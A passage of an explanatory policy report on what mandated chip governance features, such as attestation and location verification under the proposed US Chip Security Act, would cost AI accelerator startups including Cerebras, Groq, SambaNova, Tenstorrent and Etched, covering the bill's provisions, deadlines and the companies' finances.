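# Compliance costs of mandated governance features for AI chip startups

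## What chip governance features are and why startups may find them harder to supply

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to train or run artificial-intelligence models. Accelerators include the graphics processors (GPUs) of Nvidia and AMD, the large incumbents, and the custom designs of much smaller companies. A governance feature lets an outside party verify or limit how someone holds or uses such a chip. The feature can be part of the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that ships with it) or a supporting service. Some accelerators already contain much of the necessary hardware because cloud customers wanted proof that their data was safe on rented machines. Governments are considering whether to make such features compulsory.

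The immediate reason is smuggling. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is a chance to divert it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The 90% confidence range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Checks on chips after sale would give investigators leads. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require such checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. Congressional leaders had agreed by early December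 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

The second, more distant reason is that states might agree to limit the development of large AI models, and each would then want to check that the others complied. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats security features on chips as one layer of verification, and the most revealing one, since every other layer has to infer what a chip is doing from the outside. It also describes severe unsolved problems, including that one side may not trust the companies that designed and made the other side's chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by technical readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

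### How a chip can prove what it is and where it is

When Nvidia manufactures an H100, a data-centre accelerator, it fuses a secret number unique to that chip into the hardware. The chip's identity and digital signatures derive from this number, called the device key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to forge one. Provisioning means putting keys and their matching certificates into chips during manufacture and recording which chip received which.

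The device key sits in the root of trust, a small protected part of the chip. When the data centre switches the H100 on, the root of trust checks the signature on the first firmware to run and lets it start only if Nvidia signed it. This check, called secure boot, prevents the owner from loading altered firmware that would report false information about the chip.

Attestation is a signed statement that proves a chip's identity and the firmware it is running, but not its location. The verifier, who today is usually a cloud customer but could be a regulator, sends an Nvidia H100 a new random number. The chip combines the number with a digital fingerprint of its firmware, signs the result and sends it back. If the signature matches the certificate on record, the reply came from that chip running that firmware, and the random number rules out a replay of an earlier reply.

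Location verification, in the form that has attracted most interest, supplies this by timing the reply. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the random number and measures how long the signed answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must lie within a distance

d = ½ × t × κ × c

of the landmark, where t is the round-trip time, c the speed of light and κ the fraction of that speed a signal reaches in the cable, about two thirds in optical fibre. If a landmark in Singapore receives the H100's answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out mainland China.

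*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that whoever controls the host computer can add delay but cannot remove it, so a fast answer proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves very little. The verifier must also know which chip answered. If a smuggler could copy the device key from an H100 in Shenzhen, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could answer for it. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), extracting a key from the die would take highly specialised tools, though a motivated smuggler might still try.

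For a chip like the H100, the step from attestation to location checks may be short. James Petrie, a compute-security specialist and former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he did not expect it to be much work, because the hardware is already there and Nvidia would need only a firmware update. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him much the same in private, although they put nothing in writing. It also reports that the industry association to which Nvidia belongs has called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Even if Petrie and Foster are right about Nvidia, a designer whose accelerator has no protected key cannot add one through a firmware update.

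### Three levels of mandate

Proposals vary widely in how much they require of the chip itself, and the cost of compliance depends heavily on which kind a government adopts.

A level 1 mandate requires location checks by software, audit or declaration. One example is the Chip Security Act, which as drafted would accept facility inspections, company attestations or timed signals ("pings"), according to Newsroom America. A company attestation here is a firm's declaration of where its chips are, not a signed reply from a chip. A startup could arrange inspections or file declarations without changing its chips. But a timed reply proves little unless it is backed by a protected key, so a firm that uses pings to meet a level 1 mandate may end up needing level 2 hardware.

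Startups may later lose that choice. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that the US Commerce Department let each company pick its own method at first, then decide after a trial period whether to prescribe one. It judges methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and favours pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads. A startup that opts for inspections to avoid a redesign could still face one a few years later. Nvidia already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that can track processors for government audits, and Faisal reports that the company will require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing to use it.

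A level 2 mandate requires a hardware root of trust with attestation. An example is a rule that every exported accelerator must be able to prove its identity and which firmware it is running, as the H100 can. Ansari rates such attestation as achievable in the near term where it builds on existing commercial hardware. Making attestation withstand a hostile state that has the chip in its own laboratory still requires research.

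A level 3 mandate requires physical tamper resistance or usage limits enforced on the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure with an added processor that could, for example, restrict where a chip operates or cap the computation used to train a model. In the version Ansari describes, an attempt to open the enclosure would wipe its secrets and could permanently disable the chip. Many level 3 schemes also rely on metering computation on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms, with their engineering staff, would need 18 months to four years to develop this function, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough to matter.

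### How a company without a factory makes a chip

Nvidia, AMD and almost all AI chip startups design their chips but own no chip factories, so they pay a contract manufacturer, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make them.

Engineers begin by describing the circuits in a specialised programming language. They write the parts that distinguish their product and license many of the others as ready-made blocks, such as the circuits that connect the chip to memory. They can also license a root of trust or take one from a reference design, which is a reusable design for a security component that several firms can build into their chips. OpenTitan and Caliptra, for example, are open-source designs for a root of trust. The engineers then verify the design by testing the circuits in simulation before any chip exists. Verification takes a large part of the effort, and every added block needs its own tests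 and its own connections to the rest of the chip.

Tape-out is when the company sends the finished design to the factory. The factory makes a set of masks, patterned plates used to print the circuit onto silicon wafers layer by layer. Manufacturing takes months. The wafers then go to packaging, where contractors usually cut them into separate chips and mount the chips with their memory and connections. Final testing follows. Provisioning has to happen somewhere in this sequence, often at a test station owned by another company in another country. Firmware development continues throughout the sequence and after the first sales.

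After tape-out, the company can still rewrite the firmware but not change the circuits. Correcting missing or faulty hardware requires a respin, a revised version that needs new masks and another manufacturing run. The company pays for both and has little new to sell while it waits. Mistakes in security hardware are especially hard to correct. Designers fix the first code of the root of trust in silicon so that nobody can alter it, which also prevents them from repairing it. Ansari notes that cryptographic circuits have a related weakness, because the hardware must be replaced if an encryption method becomes obsolete.

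The date of a rule can therefore matter as much as its content. A requirement that arrives a year before tape-out adds design work, but one that arrives a month after tape-out means respinning the chip or waiting for the next generation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that development would probably take at least two years longer if location checks required new chips with better security. A device fitted beside an existing accelerator might take one to two years to develop, plus another year for mass production and retrofitting.

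### Costs that do not shrink with the company

One-time engineering cost covers spending on design, licences, verification and masks, and does not grow with the number of chips sold. Per-unit cost is incurred on every chip and, for a governance feature, includes the extra silicon, the time on the test line to write a key, and any royalty on a licensed block. Inspection costs fall between the two because they depend more on the number of sites than on the number of chips.

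The silicon for governance features need not cost much. One level 3 design that Ansari describes would spread 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The expense comes from designing the blocks, testing them and persuading an outside reviewer that they are sound, which takes about the same work whether the firm sells a thousand chips or a million.

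*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only system of timed location checks would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Suppose every chip designer had to pay the full $1 million for its own system. The cost per chip would be $1,000 for a firm that sold 1,000 chips over the period and $1 for a firm that sold a million. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the accelerators it builds with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. Spread over that quarter's chips alone, the $1 million would come to $1.25 per chip.

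This illustration is probably a poor forecast. The IAPS figure covers software but not new silicon, and CSET concluded two years later that the cost of location verification would be feasible but "non-trivial". But CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, in which case no designer would need a whole system of its own. Chip counts can also mislead. Cerebras sells a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, so it ships few units per dollar of sales. Compliance cost as a share of sales is a fairer way to compare companies whose products differ this much.

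Not every cost falls more heavily on a small firm. A company with one product has only one design to change and certify, and if it sells to only a few data centres, it has few sites to inspect. It is unclear how far these advantages offset the fixed costs, which a much larger competitor can spread over hundreds of thousands of chips.

The startups considered here are Cerebras, Groq, SambaNova, Tenstorrent and Etched. For each of them the burden of a mandate has four parts:

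- Design: adding the feature to the chip and its firmware, and testing that it works.
- Operation: provisioning keys, protecting the records, and answering verifiers for as long as the chips remain in use.
- Certification: testing by an accredited laboratory or reviewer against a published security standard, if the law or a customer demands it.
- Delay: the sales a company loses while it finishes the other work, which can hurt most when it has only one product to sell.

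## What the proposed US law would require of a chip designer

How much of this burden a startup would carry depends on the law's wording, and the Chip Security Act has gone through several versions. The version below is the one its sponsor, Congressman Bill Huizenga, offered in June 2026 as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, hoping to add it to the annual defence bill. It was not yet law in early December 2026, and the final wording may differ.

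### Which chips and which companies

The amendment applies to products in export classifications 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, which the Commerce Department uses for advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and related products with encryption. It also covers anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar", but excludes central processing units, most network switches, and chips that are not for data centres. The definition does not depend on company size, so a startup that exports a few hundred data-centre accelerators would face the same duty as Nvidia.

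Within a year of enactment, Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for every such product exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, which is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds.

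The duty applies to transfers, so it could cover chips that a startup sold years earlier. For example, a Californian startup might sell 500 accelerators to a data centre in Malaysia before the rule takes effect, and the data centre might resell them to another Malaysian company in 2029. The resale would be an in-country transfer, and on a plain reading the chips would need a mechanism that their designer may never have planned for.

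The amendment does not direct Commerce to regulate chips inside the United States. A startup whose customers all run their data centres there would have little to do to comply unless a customer later moved the chips abroad.

The amendment does not specify which company must provide the mechanism. Commerce must seek public comment on which categories of people the duty should cover. A rule of construction, which guides how the amendment is interpreted, excludes firms that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, so the designer is the most likely candidate. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Bill Huizenga's office on an earlier version, describes the bill as a requirement on "advanced chip manufacturers". A startup could not pass the duty to the company that fabricates its chips, though it might share it by contract with a distributor or the data centre.

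### The permitted means

The amendment lists three kinds of mechanism and lets Commerce accept others. All three are level 1 measures, but they would not suit the startup with the Malaysian customer equally well.

On-site audits or inventories require no changes to the chip. An inspector visits the data centre and checks that the 500 accelerators are there. The amendment requires only that audits be "periodic". It does not specify who inspects, how often, or how many chips the inspector must see, and the price depends on all three. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues for random or very short-notice visits, because an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the objection is sound, and Commerce might well share it. A startup that budgets for one scheduled visit a year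 could have to pay for more.

Declarations look cheaper still. The data centre's operator periodically confirms that it can account for all the chips. The operator must be a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. US companies must also satisfy Commerce that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia could probably qualify. An independent Malaysian customer would need Commerce's approval. A startup could use declarations if it ran the foreign data centre itself and sold computing time instead of chips, but that is a different business and needs far more capital.

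The remaining listed option is to ping a trusted landmark server using secure software or firmware. Newsroom America calls this the toughest of the options, and it would be hardest for a startup whose chip has no protected key. Commerce may also accept any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip, so a startup could propose its own, such as a separate device fitted beside the accelerator.

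A startup might not get to choose its own mechanism. The amendment lets Commerce require different mechanisms for different regions and parties, and Rehman also reads the bill as leaving the choice to Commerce. For example, Commerce could accept audits for a startup's chips in Norway but require pings for the same chips in Malaysia. It may vary the requirement based on national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. A company's size and ability to pay are not grounds for varying it, although Commerce could reasonably conclude that a firm with two foreign customers poses less risk than one with two thousand.

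### Records, reports and penalties

Commerce may keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad. To maintain this record, it may demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. Factories are exempt from providing the mechanism, but they could still receive these requests.

The record is optional for Commerce. Rehman considers this a mistake because the data could later help verify a treaty. A startup should probably plan for the record-keeping anyway. If it sells through resellers, it may not know who has its chips, and would need contracts requiring each buyer to report resales. A company with only a few customers could keep the record in a spreadsheet.

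The final rule may also require a chip designer to notify Commerce whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, even if there is no evidence of smuggling. If the Malaysian data centre loses its network connection, the startup may have to account for 500 chips that have stopped responding. The rule would have to allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting, but the startup would still need someone to notice the failure and follow it up. The rule could also require the company to report evidence of tampering.

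A violation of Huizenga's amendment would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and carry that act's penalties. The act allows civil fines of $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Commerce can also bar an offender from exporting, and wilful violations can lead to prison. For a startup that depends on one or two foreign contracts, losing the right to export could be worse than the fine. The amendment also adopts the 2018 act's protection for confidential business information and its exemption from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal rule in court.

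### The clock, and when costlier duties could arrive

The first four time limits below run from enactment, and the last runs from the day the Commerce Department completes its assessment. The dates in the last column are illustrative and assume that the law is enacted on 31 December 2026 and that the department takes all the time allowed.

| Time limit | Step | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 29 July 2027 |
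| 270 days | Commerce publishes a proposed rule | 27 September 2027 |
| One year | Commerce issues the final rule and the first duty applies | 31 December 2027 |
| Two years | Commerce completes its first assessment of enhanced mechanisms | 31 December 2028 |
| Two further years | Commerce's power to require those mechanisms runs out | 31 December 2030 |

Commerce could act before these deadlines. If it used all the time available, a startup would have about three months between the proposed rule and the final one. The amendment provides no grace period after that. Nobody can redesign, manufacture and test a chip in three months, so the first duty is workable only if companies can meet it with the chips they already have.

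Commerce must rely on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, and the amendment does not direct it to require physical hardware changes for location verification. The first duty is therefore a level 1 mandate. For a startup with no protected key in its chip, audits and declarations would be the natural way to comply, if Commerce accepts them for the countries where the startup's customers are.

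The second phase could cost much more. In the two-year assessment, Commerce must examine methods that prevent people from tampering with, disabling or manipulating chips. It must estimate what each method would cost, how much it would slow the chip, whether it would introduce new vulnerabilities and what an attacker would have to spend to defeat it at scale. If Commerce then finds an enhanced mechanism appropriate, it may require exporters to build it in, which could mean a root of trust with attestation (level 2) or tamper-resistant packaging (level 3).

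Under the rules of construction, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area), or anything else that may hinder a chip's function. This means Congress would not be ordering Commerce to impose such features, but it would not clearly be forbidding them either. The line about physical hardware changes covers only location verification, so Commerce could argue that tamper-resistant packaging serves another purpose and falls outside it.

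The assessment repeats every year for three years after the first. The wording is unclear on whether each repetition opens a new two-year window. If it does, a startup could face new hardware requirements as late as the end of 2033.

A startup that begins designing a chip in 2027 might sell it from 2029 into the early 2030s, and would have to decide whether to include a root of trust before Commerce had finished its first assessment. If it left one out and Commerce later required it, the company would need a respin or would lose its exports until its next generation of chips. If it included one, it might spend the money for nothing, unless its customers wanted the security anyway.

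### How the bill has softened

Each version of the bill has been easier on chip companies than the last. According to Rehman, the May 2025 text gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first duty and to set up reporting of diversion and tampering. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allowed a year for both. Under the May 2025 text, the assessment of enhanced mechanisms was due one year after enactment, and Commerce "shall" require the ones it found appropriate. The March version moved the assessment to two years after enactment and changed "shall" to "may". Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, explains the longer deadlines, but offers no evidence.

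The June amendment kept those deadlines but loosened two other provisions. The March text required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires them only as far as they are consistent with Commerce's recommendations to Congress, which must be technically feasible and cost-effective. The March text also made reports of failed checks a compulsory part of the final rule, and the June text makes them optional.

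The change from "shall" to "may" probably helps startups more than the extra months do. The costly second phase would have been mandatory, but now Commerce can decide whether to require it.

### Feasible for whom?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new", "untested" and potentially infeasible. But according to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

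Neither statement is strong evidence. Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, while the association represents companies that would have to pay for compliance. The statements may not conflict, since Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already contain protected keys and the association has to consider members whose chips may not. The association's objection also predates the June amendment, which ties the first duty more closely to what is feasible.

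The more pressing problem for a startup is that the amendment does not specify whose capabilities determine what is feasible. If Commerce judges by what Nvidia can do, it could find pings feasible and require them from everyone, including designers whose chips cannot support them. If it judges by what every designer can do with existing hardware, it would have to keep audits or declarations available. Commerce could avoid choosing between these standards by using its power to vary mechanisms by party, asking for pings from some companies and audits from others.

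### What small firms get

The amendment does not exempt small firms or set a minimum number of chips for the duty to apply. It also gives new companies no extra time or money to comply.

The waiver would be of little use to a single startup. Commerce may waive requirements only if it finds, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments, that all of the following hold:

- The mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness.
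- They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
- Existing export-control powers have not adequately dealt with competition from a sufficient volume of foreign chips that escape the requirements.

It must also give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis. The three conditions apply to the country as a whole, so a startup could show that compliance would bankrupt it and still meet none of them, particularly if Nvidia was coping well.

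Commerce must consult companies in the chip supply chain, which gives small firms a say in the rule. It must also analyse the costs and develop incentives for the industry to adopt the mechanisms. It does not have to break the costs down by size of company, and an average dominated by Nvidia's sales could make a requirement that is expensive for small firms look cheap. The form of the incentives is open. They could include better access to foreign markets, because Commerce's reports must include any recommendations it has for relaxing export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. A startup with a secure chip might then be able to sell in countries that are hard to supply today.

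### Where the bill stands

Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025 with seven original cosponsors, including Foster, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

The June amendment does not seem to have reached the House floor. Huizenga's only entry in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments to the defence bill, concerns the AUKUS partnership with Australia and Britain. The list skips one number, so it is not quite conclusive. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July, while the Senate remained stalled on its own version. A week earlier, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) had cited several sources who expected the Senate manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes, to include the Chip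 Security Act and two other export-control bills.

The provision would therefore apparently enter the final bill through negotiations between the leaders of the two chambers. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave what Faisal describes as the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico, which more cautiously called this a significant endorsement of measures that lawmakers "want included".

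Congress had not released the combined package when Faisal wrote on 4 December, but was expected to do so within days. According to Faisal, Commerce would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. This matches the June amendment, but Faisal's summary is too brief to show whether the amendment's waiver, deadlines and rules of construction survived. Both chambers must still pass the package and the president must sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the package.

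Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which operators would need a licence to run advanced GPUs and a chip could not connect until someone had verified the licence. If the chip itself enforced that check, this would be a level 3 mandate, which a startup could not satisfy with audits.

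## The startups' finances, sales and existing security hardware

The Chip Security Act would put the same duty on every designer that exports data-centre accelerators, but the five companies considered here now have little in common. Cerebras is a listed company with annual sales approaching $1 billion. Groq has licensed its technology to Nvidia and lost most of its staff in the process. SambaNova, Tenstorrent and Etched remain private, and each raised more than $1 billion in 2026. The companies' fundraising is easy to document, but foreign sales are known in some detail only for Cerebras, and it is even harder to establish what security hardware the chips contain.

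### Cerebras

Cerebras's wafer-sized processor is now in its third generation. The company sells it only as part of complete systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. Cerebras also rents out computing through its own cloud and its partners' clouds.

Cerebras's revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $510 million in 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) gives net income of $87.9 million for 2025, after a loss of $484.8 million the year before. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 14 May 2026 (Kansal, 2026), and Cerebras (2026) reported that the listing raised $6.4 billion. The company forecasts core revenue, an adjusted measure, of $940 million to $960 million for 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Cerebras made a loss again in the third quarter, much of it from $155.1 million of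 stock-based pay.

Cerebras can therefore afford a good deal of security engineering, though it may be shorter of people than of money. At the end of 2025 it had 708 employees (426 of them in the United States) to design the processor, the system around it and the software, and to run the cloud.

Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* reports that 86% of Cerebras's 2025 revenue came from two related customers in the United Arab Emirates. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) accounted for 62% and the technology group G42 for 24%. The exported share of 2025 sales is uncertain and could be well below 86%. Futurum Group also puts revenue from customers billed in the United States at $187.6 million, which leaves about $322 million, or 63%, billed abroad. The two Emirati customers accounted for about $439 million, so at least $116 million of their spending must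 have been billed in the United States. A billing address also doesn't show where a machine is located.

The exports that did take place needed licences. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, discloses licences to ship CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 systems to G42 and MBZUAI. Cerebras and the customer must meet "rigorous security and compliance obligations" to prevent diversion and abuse. The company expects to spend more on processes, technology and staff to manage these obligations, and warns that the government could revoke a licence after Cerebras has built the machines. It also warns that licensing may favour competitors with more influence in Washington.

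This is the closest thing to direct evidence of how a smaller designer copes with a governance duty. Cerebras accepted the conditions and kept its largest customers. But the passage on the licences doesn't list the conditions or what they cost, and the case was favourable because two related buyers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars justify a dedicated compliance team. A designer that sold a few systems to each of 40 foreign buyers would have many more sites to monitor and much less revenue from each.

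Cerebras is also moving towards renting out computing capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million of its $210.8 million revenue, while hardware sales fell to $68.9 million from $96.8 million a year earlier. OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity over three years in a deal worth more than $20 billion. Machines that Cerebras keeps in American data centres would fall outside the amendment. The company has contracted for data-centre space in Europe, and machines it ships there would be exports. If Commerce allowed declarations, Cerebras could use them for these machines because it is headquartered in the US and would operate the machines itself.

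Renting may not remain a way around export rules. Cerebras says in its prospectus that it is monitoring the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that could affect outside access to its computers. The company still plans to grow in Britain and the Emirates and to expand into India, the rest of Europe and Asia through its Cerebras for Nations programme.

In an August statement, Cerebras (2026) named AMD among its "customers and partners", along with OpenAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and CrowdStrike. Its prospectus had listed AMD as a competitor three months earlier. Cerebras did not specify in the statement what AMD buys or supplies. The list omits Nvidia, which the prospectus also names as a competitor. An agreement with Microsoft could bring Cerebras revenue from the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales*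 (2026).

### Groq after the Nvidia deal

DIGITIMES's *Nvidia-Groq US$20 billion acquisition* (2026), despite its title, describes a deal in which Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology for inference (running trained AI models) and key Groq staff moved to Nvidia. The price was roughly $20 billion. Press reports often say that Nvidia bought Groq, but Groq still exists, although ServerNews' *Круг замкнулся* (2026) reports that most of its employees moved to Nvidia.

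Some former Groq engineers have sued the company's board over its deal with Nvidia, Downing (2026) reports in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. They allege that the deal gave Nvidia both Groq's processor, the LPU, and the team that built it, and that the board kept billions of dollars from other shareholders.

The remaining company is mainly a cloud business. In June 2026 it confirmed that it was raising $650 million to rebuild as an inference provider (Dina, 2026, *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*). In August it joined Nvidia's programme for cloud partners, which certifies it to design, deploy and operate systems based on Nvidia accelerators anywhere in the world. It now plans to install Groq 3 LPX racks, which Nvidia built on Groq's technology. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year* cites a CNBC report that these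 racks are in full production and that another cloud company, Nebius, will deploy them.

If the duty falls on designers, Nvidia would have to provide the mechanism for the newest Groq chips. Groq would be an operator, keeping an inventory and admitting inspectors. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq could presumably still design accelerators, but it would have to rebuild much of its engineering team first.

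Older chips are a more practical problem. Before the deal, Groq had installed accelerators it designed in Saudi Arabia. If that equipment is later resold, Groq could have to provide a governance mechanism for it, even though the company no longer employs most of the people who designed the equipment.

### SambaNova, Tenstorrent and Etched

SambaNova sells systems built around its own accelerator, the reconfigurable dataflow unit (RDU). In February 2026 it raised $350 million at a valuation of about $2 billion, after talks to sell itself to Intel for roughly $1.6 billion failed (董, *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍*). By July, it had completed the first part of a $1 billion round that valued it at $11 billion (SambaNova, 2026). Intel owns about 9% of SambaNova and is also a customer. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, is SambaNova's executive chairman.

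SambaNova's actual sales are much less clear. Its chief executive says a planned cloud provider backed by the investment firm Vista Equity Partners has committed to $3.5 billion of revenue, but 董 could not obtain the company's current revenue. Some of its sales are abroad. It supplies hardware and software to the oil company Saudi Aramco, and the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *SambaNova融资10亿估值110亿 摩根大通成AI推理伙伴* (2026), lists several Japanese companies and government-backed cloud projects among its users. Neither account gives the sums or licence terms of these sales. The same site reports that the bank JPMorgan will install SN40L and SN50 systems on its own premises, and that SambaNova is more likely to list its shares than to accept any of the takeover approaches it still receives.

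Tenstorrent sells complete machines, including its Galaxy servers, and licenses its processor designs to customers for use in their own chips (Move the Needle, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5bn to scale its alternative to Nvidia’s AI computing*, 2026). In October 2026 it raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion, up from $2.6 billion in December 2024 (Rojas, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion to challenge Nvidia on AI chips*, 2026).

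Tenstorrent is still independent and chose to raise money from investors. *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report in June that Qualcomm might pay $8 billion to $10 billion for the company. Tenstorrent's chief executive, Jim Keller, denied this in July, according to TechNews' *傳高通百億美元收購 Tenstorrent？* (2026). Dina's (2026) headline, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks*, nonetheless describes the funding round as following takeover talks.

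Etched, the youngest of the five, started in 2022 and shipped its first rack in July 2026, to the trading firm Jane Street. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street*, reports that Jane Street and a fund linked to TSMC took part in an $800 million financing in June. Jane Street then led a $700 million round in August that valued Etched at $21 billion. Etched reports more than $1 billion in customer contracts, according to *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026), but these are promises of revenue, and most of the racks have yet to be built. The company designs its chips and racks together, so it controls most of the places where a security component could go.

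These three companies are startups in the ordinary sense, though very rich. Cerebras is harder to classify because US securities law still treats it as an "emerging growth company", which reduces its reporting duties, but with $6.4 billion from a public listing it is no longer a startup in the usual sense. Groq is more a small cloud company than a chip startup.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that a software system of location checks would cost under $1 million, which would be negligible for any of these startups. Even a hardware project that cost many times more would not exhaust the money they have raised. A mandate would be a much greater threat to a company in the position Etched was in during 2024. Etched then had a chip to finish and no product to sell, so it would have had to use investors' money for every month of additional design work.

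### What the companies disclose about security hardware

According to the Cerebras prospectus, TSMC fabricates the wafers, the contractor ASE adds a layer of wiring, and Cerebras does the final packaging and testing of the wafer at its own site in Sunnyvale, California. Cerebras also tests each finished system and keeps records that trace every product. The prospectus does not mention secure boot, device keys or attestation where it discusses manufacturing or export licences.

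That omission is weak evidence, because companies write prospectuses for investors, who care more about speed and customers than about which code a chip runs first. Cerebras may well have protections that it describes only in technical manuals. Coverage of SambaNova's, Tenstorrent's and Etched's funding is even less informative, since it concerns money, customers and performance and gives no indication of whether their chips have a protected key. Commerce would have to ask the companies, and it could do so when it carries out its duty to consult the industry.

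Nvidia added attestation for cloud customers, but these firms may have had less reason to build it because some of the systems they sell run on customers' own premises. Cerebras markets its on-premises systems to customers who want full control of their data and equipment, including national laboratories and the US Department of Defense. JPMorgan will likewise run SambaNova's systems inside the bank. Such customers get their security largely from owning the machine and controlling access to the room. They may want signed firmware to protect against sabotage, but they have little need for a chip that can prove its identity to an outside party.

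Customers who rent chips have a stronger reason to want such proof, though perhaps less so when the cloud company also designed the chip. A Cerebras Cloud customer who receives a signed statement about the firmware relies on Cerebras for both the machine and the signature. Those roles would be separate if an outside cloud company hosted the system. AWS has signed a binding term sheet to install Cerebras systems in its data centres, and a customer there might reasonably ask for evidence that does not depend on AWS's word. Commercial demand could therefore push Cerebras towards the hardware that a level 2 mandate would require, but the only AWS standards the prospectus describes are for performance, scale and reliability.

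Much of these companies' current hardware is too far along to have a root of trust added. Etched's first rack is already with a customer, and SambaNova unveiled the SN50 in February 2026, four months before the amendment's text appeared. If either product lacks a protected key, it would need a respin or a successor. Cerebras may have more time to change the CS-4, which its prospectus still described in May as a future system, depending on how close the processor was to tape-out.

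### How the product changes the task

Each wafer-sized Cerebras processor contains as much silicon as dozens of ordinary chips, so an inspector has fewer processors to identify, and a verifier needs only one signed reply from each. However, the size complicates manufacturing. Every wafer has some defects, which Cerebras tolerates by including spare cores and memory, but a defect in the root of trust could make the entire processor unusable. The designers would probably want several copies of the root of trust on the wafer, with a way to ensure that only one holds the processor's identity.

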